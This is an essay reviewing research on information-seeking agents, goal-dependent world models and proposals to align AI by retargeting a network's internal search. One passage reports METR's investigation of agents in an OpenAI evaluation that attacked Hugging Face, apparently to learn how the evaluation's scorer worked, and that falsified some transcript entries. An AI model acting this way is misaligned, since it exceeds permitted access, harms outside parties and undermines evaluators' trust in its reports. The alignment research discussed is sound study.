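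Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same idea to agents that can ask their users to clarify a request. The agent asks only if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the burden of interrupting the user. In four settings, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, this method did at least as well as the best rules the researchers had tuned by hand for each.

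Most of these tests look for too little exploration, but an agent can also use too many resources to get information. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) examines a rule for choosing between answering a question by thinking and answering it by search, which uses more tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes). The agent first answers twice by thinking. If the two answers agree, it relies on thinking, and otherwise it searches. Compared with always searching, this rule saved 3,451 tokens per question, but the two trial answers used 2,210 of them. The success rate also fell by 1.87 percentage points. With a token penalty that works out to half a point per thousand, the agent did 1.25 points worse overall. It would have done 0.14 points worse even if the trial answers had used no tokens, because they did not predict well enough when thinking would be sufficient.

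So language models respond to uncertainty, but often less than would be best, and how much less depends on the model and the task. GPT-5 is the newest model in the tests with delegated arithmetic, hidden trees and Battleship. OpenAI released it in August 2025 and has since replaced it, so those results may understate what current agents can do.

Agents have also sought information outside such controlled tests. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

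This resembles probing, but a motive inferred from transcripts is weak evidence that the probing was optimal. Many of the transcripts lacked small parts, and agents had falsified some entries in about 7 per cent of them. Because there was so much text, METR left most of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable and inclined to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Even if the inferred motive is right, checking that the probing was optimal would require knowing how much the agents expected to gain from understanding the scorer, what they gave up by trying and what else they could have done. An agent that investigates everything out of habit might give the same reasons in its transcripts.

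### Models that are accurate where the agent goes

Agents that have learned to finish tasks quickly may see little of the world around them. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) attributes gaps in agents' knowledge of their environments mainly to this. Developers usually optimise agents to complete a task in as few steps as possible, which gives the agents little reason to look at anything else. This explanation is plausible and is what one would expect from the two-lever example, but it is an interpretation of the agents' failures and was not tested by changing their goals.

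*Look Before You Leap* (2026) separates exploring from acting. Different agents first explore three text-based environments for up to 100 steps without a task. The same model, Qwen3-4B, then attempts the tasks with or without the information they gathered, so any difference in results between explorers comes from what they found. Poor exploration sometimes made Qwen3-4B perform worse than no exploration did. An ideal Bayesian would never expect to do worse with free information, so Qwen3-4B must have used the information badly.

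MuZero provides more detailed evidence about agents that learn an explicit model of their world. This DeepMind program learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games at a very high level. It learns a model of the game and uses it to search for good moves. The model is trained to predict only future rewards, the value of future positions and the moves that MuZero's own search will choose, not what the next screen or board will look like. According to the theory behind this, called value equivalence, a model is good enough for planning if it gives the right value for every policy the planner might consider.

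In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether MuZero's models meet that standard. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From many positions, they tried every possible sequence of the next few actions (eight in Cart Pole and four in the other two) and compared the model's predicted reward with the actual reward. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. This pattern appeared in all three environments and seemed to become stronger with training.

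They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later, better policies. This limits what an agent can gain by planning, because a search through the model won't find a good policy if the model assigns that policy the wrong value. The skipper who always steered by −0.6x had a similar problem. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because He and colleagues looked only five steps ahead there, compared with ten in the other two environments.

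MuZero copes with this by searching mostly the moves that its policy prior, a learned guess about which moves are good, favors. Jinke He and colleagues replaced the prior with one that treated all moves alike, and they had the search estimate values by playing out random moves in the model. In Cart Pole, the agent still planned with some success, though far less than when it searched the same way using the true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, planning with the learned model failed completely. The prior therefore also keeps the search in the region where the model is accurate.

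These results show that the model's accuracy depends on the policy that gathered its data. The policy depends on the reward, which suggests that what the model gets right depends on the goal, but He and colleagues didn't test this by varying the reward. Their experiments also can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the training target. MuZero's model learns to predict rewards and values, so the goal would shape it even if the data came from an agent that acted at random. One could separate the two effects by training agents on different rewards in the same environment, then training each one's model on the other's data.

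He and colleagues limit their conclusions to MuZero, which they studied in three deterministic environments. A model that learns to predict whole observations might generalise better to unfamiliar policies, because it has more to match in training, but they leave that question open.

### Memory that drops what the goal does not need

The clearest evidence for an estimator that depends on the goal comes from agents with a memory. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent neural networks to predict how much reward would follow each possible action, given everything the agent had seen and done so far. These networks read their inputs one at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. They were not explicitly trained to estimate the state of the world.

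Lambrechts and colleagues chose environments where they could compute the belief of an ideal Bayesian agent, or approximate it closely. They then estimated the mutual information between this belief and the network's hidden state, which measures in bits how much information one gives about the other. In one environment, a T-shaped maze, the first observation shows which arm holds the treasure, and the agent has to remember this while it walks down a long corridor. With a corridor of 50 steps, the belief contains at most 6.67 bits, and the best networks reached about 6.5, so they had learned something very close to a complete filter.

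The agent has to remember only one bit to choose the correct arm. The other bits concern its position in the corridor, which is also useful to the networks because they were trained to predict discounted reward. Finding the treasure earns 4 points, but each step of delay reduces its present value by 2 per cent, so from the far end of the corridor it is worth only about 1.5. The information a learned estimator keeps therefore depends on what it is trained to predict, which can require more information than acting well does.

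Networks with more information about the belief also tended to earn more reward. The correlation was 0.82 in this maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other four environments. Both quantities increase during training, so the correlation doesn't show that the information caused the higher reward.

Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables unrelated to the reward. Each one drifts at random, and the agent receives a noisy reading of it at every step. When the drift and the reading noise both have variance 1, each variable follows the same model as the unsteered boat with the ordinary receiver from the beginning. The agent receives these readings whatever it does, so its actions have no dual effect on these variables, and differences in what it chose to observe can't explain what the networks learned about them.

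During training, the hidden states came to contain more information about the variables that mattered for the reward and less about those that didn't. This continued long after the agents had found the best policy. The same happened in a second environment, where an agent has to climb a mountain using noisy readings of its altitude. Agents there also took longer to find the best policy when there were more irrelevant variables.

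When a network learns to predict reward, irrelevant readings only add noise to its predictions, so training tends to suppress them. The trained networks tended to keep only the readings they needed. An ideal Bayesian with unlimited memory would have no reason to discard the rest.

The agents did not completely forget the irrelevant variables. In the maze with four irrelevant variables, the hidden state still contained more information about those four at the end of training than about the variables that mattered. There is much more to know about four drifting quantities than about a position in a corridor, so the direction of change is better evidence here than the final amount. Each result averages only four training runs.

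As with MuZero, the goal stayed the same throughout. The researchers made some variables irrelevant by design and trained no network under a second reward that would have made them useful. The experiment therefore shows that a trained memory favours what its goal requires, but it did not test whether a different goal would have produced a different memory from the same readings, so that remains an inference.

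The memory is also most reliable when the agent behaves as it normally would. When Lambrechts and colleagues made some or all of the agent's actions random, the hidden states still became more informative about the belief during training, but they were less informative the more random the actions were. Exploring during training probably helped the agents cope with unfamiliar histories, and learning to predict the reward for every action, including ones they would not take, may also have helped.

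Studies of networks that solve mazes or play the puzzle game Sokoban have looked directly at where a network holds information about a variable, and whether it keeps that information separate from whatever represents the goal. Mutual information does not show either of these things.

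## Looking inside a network for a goal and a neutral world model

Some AI safety researchers hope to find an agent's goal inside its network and change it without changing the agent's knowledge. This would work for the boat's two-part controller, because an engineer can recompute the control law for a new objective and keep the Kalman filter. The researchers expect to find something similar in networks that nobody designed in two parts.

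Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, states the idea most directly. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes, and alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Wentworth argues that developers with very good interpretability tools could align a system by editing it, a strategy called "Just Retarget the Search". They would find the network's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. They would then find its general-purpose search process, which can look for ways to reach any target, and make that concept the target. The strategy assumes that the network has formed such a concept and contains such a search process.

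This is attractive mainly because it would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that a network comes out of training with a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. The developers would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth also expects that they would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while the search is still forming, and doesn't consider the plan robust enough for a superintelligence.

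Ruthenis (2023), in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, proposes an approach that requires less from interpretability tools. Developers would need to read and edit only the AI's world model. They could then find a concept in the model and train the AI to pursue it. They could also discard everything except the world model and either train a new policy on top of it or write a search algorithm for it by hand. In a later proposal, *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis plans to build an "inert" world model from the start, with no agent on top.

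### Why a goal might be easy to replace

Ruthenis and Wentworth both give reasons to expect a network to have this structure. A planner can't tell in advance which facts will matter for a given goal, so Ruthenis expects it to need access to all of them. If several parts of the network read from the same store of facts, those facts need a consistent format, and a researcher who worked out the format could read the whole store. The need for a single store also grows as tasks become connected. An AI that plays chess and argues with people could keep a separate model for each. But if it does both with the same person at once, a heated argument may affect that person's chess, so the AI does better with one model that covers both.

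Wentworth argues that good search methods break a problem into subproblems and search for solutions to those, so the search process has to accept many different targets anyway. In the comments on the post, Wentworth says that developers would need to change only the outermost target, and the search would find new subproblems to suit it. People seem to work similarly. One of Wentworth's examples is a colleague who, over a couple of years, had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates.

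If these arguments are right, developers could change what a very capable agent pursues without having to teach it anything again. That conclusion relies on three premises:

- The agent's world model is equally useful for any goal.
- The goal is a separate part of the network, and the planner combines it with the model.
- After the replacement, the agent pursues the new goal competently.

All three hold for the skipper with the ordinary receiver. The dual effect makes each of them doubtful.

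### Knowledge that the old goal never needed

An agent's goal can shape its world model even when the agent has no influence over its data. Under the Gooder Regulator Theorem, which Ruthenis cites, an AI that performs a task optimally has to keep the information that affects its best action. An AI that learns to drive a car would therefore notice heavy clouds, which may bring rain, but could discard everything about planes in the sky. One reader objected that training can affect which ways of modelling the world get left out. Ruthenis agreed that an AI would learn only the levels of abstraction it had a use for, but expected it to have concrete concepts for most targets developers might choose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise describes a world model as capturing selected properties relevant to its intended purpose.

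The driving AI had planes in view, but under a dual effect an agent may never have collected the relevant data. The skipper who was heading for the centreline tested only the first lever, so she knows nothing about the second. If someone now changes her destination to the buoy and she has to cast off at once, her best command is to stay put, at a cost of 9. A skipper who had been heading for the buoy all along would have an expected cost of 3.94.

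This skipper at least knows how little she knows. A trained network may keep no record of its uncertainty about things that never affected its reward. Suppose that its model contains the number 0.5 for the second gain, left over from the start of training, and that nothing has ever corrected it. A search process that takes this number as the truth gives the command −6, since 0.5 × (−6) + 3 = 0. If the gain really comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected cost is

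36 × 1 + 9 = 45

which is five times the cost of staying put. The search works perfectly and has the right target, but it takes the boat further from the buoy. So retargeting is much safer if the model records where it is unreliable.

A thin model matters less if the agent can still run tests. If the retargeted skipper has time for another test before casting off, she can test the second lever and from then on do as well as someone who had always been heading for the buoy, having wasted only the fuel for her first test. Developers who extract the model and discard the agent lose this option. Ruthenis notes that a world model without a policy could not grow by itself. A new policy that learns entirely inside the extracted model can't discover anything the model lacks, and it will learn to test the second lever only if the model includes how the boat would respond to a test.

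### Signals that depend on both belief and goal

A researcher could try to locate the goal and the world model by looking for internal signals that change when the goal changes and others that change when the facts change. However, an agent that seeks information needs some signal for the value of a measurement, which depends on both the goal and the world model. The table shows the value of a free test of the first lever when u = 2.

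| Destination | What the skipper knows about the first lever | Worth of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Centreline | Nothing (variance 1) | 5.06 |
| Centreline | Its exact gain | 0 |
| Buoy | Nothing (variance 1) | 0 |
| Buoy | Its exact gain | 0 |

This signal looks like part of the goal if a researcher changes the destination while the skipper knows nothing about the lever, and like part of the world model if the researcher changes the skipper's knowledge while she is heading for the centreline. A researcher who studies only skippers heading for the buoy won't find it.

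Developers who misclassify a signal inside the network can do harm when they edit the network. Suppose they change the destination to the buoy before the skipper has run any test. If they think the signal represents a fact about the world, such as "the first lever is important", they will leave it in place, and she will test the first lever, at a total cost of 11. If they think it is part of the old goal, they will delete it, and she will test nothing, at a cost of 9. If the skipper instead calculates the value of each test from her current belief and destination, she will test the second lever, at an expected cost of 5.94. The developers would therefore need to know whether the agent stores the value of a test or calculates it.

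Other signals also depend on both belief and goal, such as a planned route or any estimate of how well things are going. These exist without a dual effect, so sorting everything in a network into knowledge and goals is too simple. But a planner normally works out a new route when it receives a new target. Its estimate of what is worth finding out may have formed slowly during training, and the network may not recalculate it for each target.

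### Old habits of inquiry

In the discussion under Wentworth's post, several readers doubted that a search process could switch targets without becoming much worse. Practical search relies on heuristics, which are rules of thumb for which possibilities to try first. One reader pointed out that A*, a standard algorithm for finding short routes, needs both a target and an estimate of the remaining distance, which can be very specific to that target. Another cited Stockfish, a chess program whose heuristics all concern winning. Those heuristics and its table of solved endgames would be useless if the goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game.

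Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance between any two points is a useful estimate of the length of the shortest path between them. A program can find such estimates automatically by dropping some of a problem's constraints, in this case the walls. Wentworth accepted that specialised systems would outperform general ones on many tasks, but expected the general ones to pose most of the danger. Another participant thought that a retargeted system might be inefficient but still good enough.

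Some heuristics for gathering information, such as checking the compass, also depend only on the environment. Others, such as testing the first lever before casting off, help with one goal but waste fuel for another. The less the goals have in common, the more heuristics will be of this second kind.

Wentworth's point about the outermost target offers a way around this. If the search generates information-gathering as a subproblem, a new outermost target will change what information the agent gathers. But this works only if the search takes into account that the agent will learn more before its later decisions, which Bar-Shalom and Tse's feedback policies don't do. A network could plan like a feedback policy and still gather information out of habits that its training had rewarded. Retargeting its search would then change where it goes but not what it investigates. MuZero's search has a related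 limitation, since it depends on a learned prior to stay where the model is accurate.

### A network that looks for cheese

Researchers have already changed what a trained network pursues, at least partly. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right-hand corner. Mini and colleagues could predict which it would do in 82.4 per cent of cases from three distances in the maze, such as the one from the cheese to the corner. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4 per cent.

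Researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the cheese. A channel is a grid of numbers, here 16 by 16, that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. The researchers tested these channels by replacing their numbers with those from another maze, then checking the network's most likely move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. That move changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

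They then set one number in one channel to a large positive value, and the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This is the closest experiment to Wentworth's proposal, but the new target worked only partly. It was less effective the further it was from the route to the top right-hand corner, so the network still tended to head for that corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better than either, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

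Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal. The channels could equally be part of a world model, since they encode the cheese's position. After the edit, the network behaves as though the cheese were somewhere else, but it might still be seeking cheese in the same way as before. Another of their results fits this reading. When they subtracted the difference that the presence of cheese makes to the network's activations, the network went to the cheese less often, and in many cases the effect was the same as hiding the cheese from it. Adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more. Even in this simple setting, researchers can change an agent's behaviour without knowing whether they have changed its goal or its world model.

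### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate model of the game. For each square, Bush and colleagues tried to predict from the network's activations whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that can detect only information the network represents fairly directly. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board alone.

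Together, these predictions look like a plan for the level. The routes seem to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes drops a route that is blocked. To check that the plan affects the agent's actions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution and changed the activations to favour the long one. The table shows how often the agent then took the long solution for edits to each of the network's three layers. As a control, they repeated the edits with random probes.

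| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The plan depends on both the walls and the aim of getting boxes onto targets, so it is distinct from both the world model and the goal. The edits also didn't change the goal, since the agent still solved the level by a longer route. Researchers can therefore find and change a plan inside a network, which is encouraging for interpretability, but these edits don't test whether a goal is separable from the world model.

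Neither experiment can test the problems that come from the dual effect. Bush and colleagues describe Sokoban as fully observable and deterministic. Mini and colleagues don't use those words for the maze, but their network receives an image of it at every step, with the cheese and the walls in view. Moving reveals nothing new in either world, so the agents have no reason to form a signal for what is worth finding out. The Sokoban agent planned better when the researchers made it stand still for five steps at the start of a level, but it used that time to compute and learned nothing new about the board.

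The same question arises for networks designed with a separate world model. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* examines two such models, trained to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read object positions and the score from the models' activations, and shifting the activations along the directions the probes found changed the models' predictions accordingly. So researchers can read a world model when they already know where it is. This doesn't tell us whether a network designed without a separate world model has one, or whether a world model would be equally good for another goal.

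### What pretraining changes

Language models start with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a collection that its developers have put together. Its predictions don't affect which text comes next, just as steering doesn't affect the variance of the skipper with the ordinary receiver. If the network had no goal and didn't choose what to look at during this phase, then the gaps in its knowledge at the end of it can't be due to an old goal that gave it no reason to look.

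This is a strong reply to the worry about thin models. Someone who retargets a language model can expect it to contain information about harbours, levers and much else that its later training never rewarded. The information has gaps where people wrote little, but the gaps are the same whatever goal the developers choose later. Pretraining is also a form of reward-free exploration that other people have already done.

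The knowledge need not form a single, tidy store. Ruthenis discusses a fact-editing method that could make a language model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome, but the edited model didn't mention the tower when the conversation was about Rome. According to *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models*, interpretability studies suggest that networks trained on tasks like the board game Othello have robust world models, while tests of their behaviour cast doubt on this.

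After pretraining, developers also train language models as agents, whose actions affect what they see. No corpus contains the facts of a particular job, such as which file in a company's code has the fault. The agent has to look for them, and it learns how to do so during agent training. Pretraining therefore makes it more likely that a retargeted agent will know enough about the world in general, but it does much less to ensure that the agent will investigate what its new goal requires.

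### Competence at many goals

A theorem provides a more general defence of the neutral world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that is competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state and receives a goal, such as "reach this state, then that one". A goal's depth n is the number of such steps it contains. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible chance of success.

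The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a channel takes a boat to the north harbour with probability 0.3, and the agent must choose between two bets on ten trips. It wins the first bet if at most k trips end in the north harbour, and the second if more than k do. Its first action shows which bet it has chosen. For k = 2, the first bet wins with probability 0.38, so the best agent takes the second. For k = 3, the first bet wins with probability 0.65, so the agent switches. From the switch alone, an observer can infer that the channel's probability lies between 0.26 and 0.36. Longer series of trips give a narrower range.

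In general, the error in a transition probability P that someone recovers in this way is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.3, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.07. For a rare event with P = 0.001, it is 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent can be competent in this sense and still know very little about rare events. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that is good only at goals for the next step does not need a model.

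The theorem supports the first premise for agents that already serve many goals. It doesn't cover agents trained on a single goal, which are the ones likely to have a thin model. It also doesn't address how an agent acquires its knowledge. Richens and colleagues trained their agents on data from random actions in an environment with 20 states, so no agent's goal could affect what it saw. The researchers recovered the environment's probabilities from these agents with low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

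Richens and colleagues also recover the model from the agent's choices, without looking inside the network. The policy must contain the information, but not necessarily in one place or in a form that a planner could use with a new goal. They say that their result doesn't establish how the agent uses the model, and that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables if it could see only part of its environment.

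Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to partially observable environments and to agents that act partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The dual effect can arise in these environments, but the proof avoids it because its goals have no time limit. An agent can achieve them as well as possible by choosing correctly between two bets at the start, then moving at random and ignoring what it observes. Cifuentes points out that the agent could achieve a goal without knowing that it has, because the goals refer to the true states, not to what the agent sees. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might need no knowledge of the underlying world.

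The proof recovers how the state changes, but not how informative the observations are in different places. A skipper could make all of these bets correctly without knowing that her receiver works better near the centreline, which she needs to know to decide where to go for a better reading. Cifuentes also suggests that the result might fail if the agent lost something by taking longer, as most agents that have to decide whether to look for information do.

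### What theory leaves open

Theorems about optimal controllers can't settle how a network is built. The separation theorem doesn't show that a network has separate parts for estimating the state and choosing actions, since a rule with two coefficients can steer the boat exactly as the two-part controller does. The dual effect doesn't rule out such a division, because weak separation still holds. A network divided this way would contain a neutral estimator, and retargeting would work well if the part that chooses actions recalculated its choices for each goal. Ruthenis's argument about shared formats gives some reason to expect training to produce a structure like this in very capable agents.

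There are also reasons to expect that a network won't cleanly separate its goal from a neutral world model. A network has limited capacity, and the agents that Lambrechts and colleagues trained came to hold less information about variables that didn't affect their reward. If a network has only ever had one goal, nothing in training favors keeping how it seeks information separate from what it knows. Finding out which of these effects is stronger will take experiments in an environment where looking makes a difference.

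### Experiments that could separate them

The tests below are inferences from the theory of the dual effect, and none of the studies above ran them. Each test changes one thing and checks which of the network's internal signals respond. The table gives the predictions for the skipper when she is heading for the centreline and has not yet tested anything.

| Signal inside the agent | Destination becomes the buoy | She learns the first lever's gain for free | A test of the first lever burns 20 times as much fuel |
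|---|---|---|---|
| Where she is heading | Changes | Same | Same |
| Uncertainty about the first lever | Same | Vanishes | Same |
| Worth of a reading, before fuel | Vanishes | Vanishes | Same |
| Whether the test is worth its fuel | Becomes "no" | Becomes "no" | Becomes "no" |
| Fixed habit of testing the first lever | Same | Same | Same |

Researchers could put the information the agent would otherwise test for into its observations at the start and see which signals disappear. A signal that exists to guide inquiry should disappear, because there is nothing left to find out. The agent's uncertainty about the lever disappears too, so researchers would also have to change the destination to tell the two apart. If the agent still tests the lever, it is following a habit. As a control, researchers could reveal a fact that doesn't matter for the goal, such as the second lever's gain, which should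 leave the value of testing the first lever unchanged.

Researchers can also keep the goal fixed and change the resources needed to look, for example by making a test burn more fuel. They have to leave the penalty per unit of fuel alone, because that penalty belongs to the objective. With 20 times the fuel, a test with u = 2 would burn 40 units to save 5.06, and the skipper should stop testing. Her destination, her uncertainty and the worth of a reading would stay the same. A researcher who had mistaken her interest in the lever for her goal would think the goal had vanished, although she was still heading for the same place.

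The maze network's environment would need only a small change for such tests. Researchers could hide the cheese until the agent steps on a particular square, train the agent to collect it, and then edit the network to seek another object that becomes visible from a different square. If the agent works out what to investigate from its current goal, as Wentworth's account of search suggests, it should go to the new square first. If it has kept its old habits, it will go to the old square, which is now useless to it. Comparing the edited agent with one trained from the start to seek the second object would show how much competence the agent lost in the edit.

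A similar test is possible for language-model agents that use files and search tools. Researchers could give such an agent the contents of a file that it normally opens first, or make each search use more of its budget, and look for activations that respond as the table predicts. The results would be harder to interpret than in a maze, because nobody can calculate exactly what a search is worth to the agent, and unusual instructions may change its behaviour for other reasons. Researchers would also have to check separately that the agent reads and believes the contents it is given, since otherwise they would not inform it.
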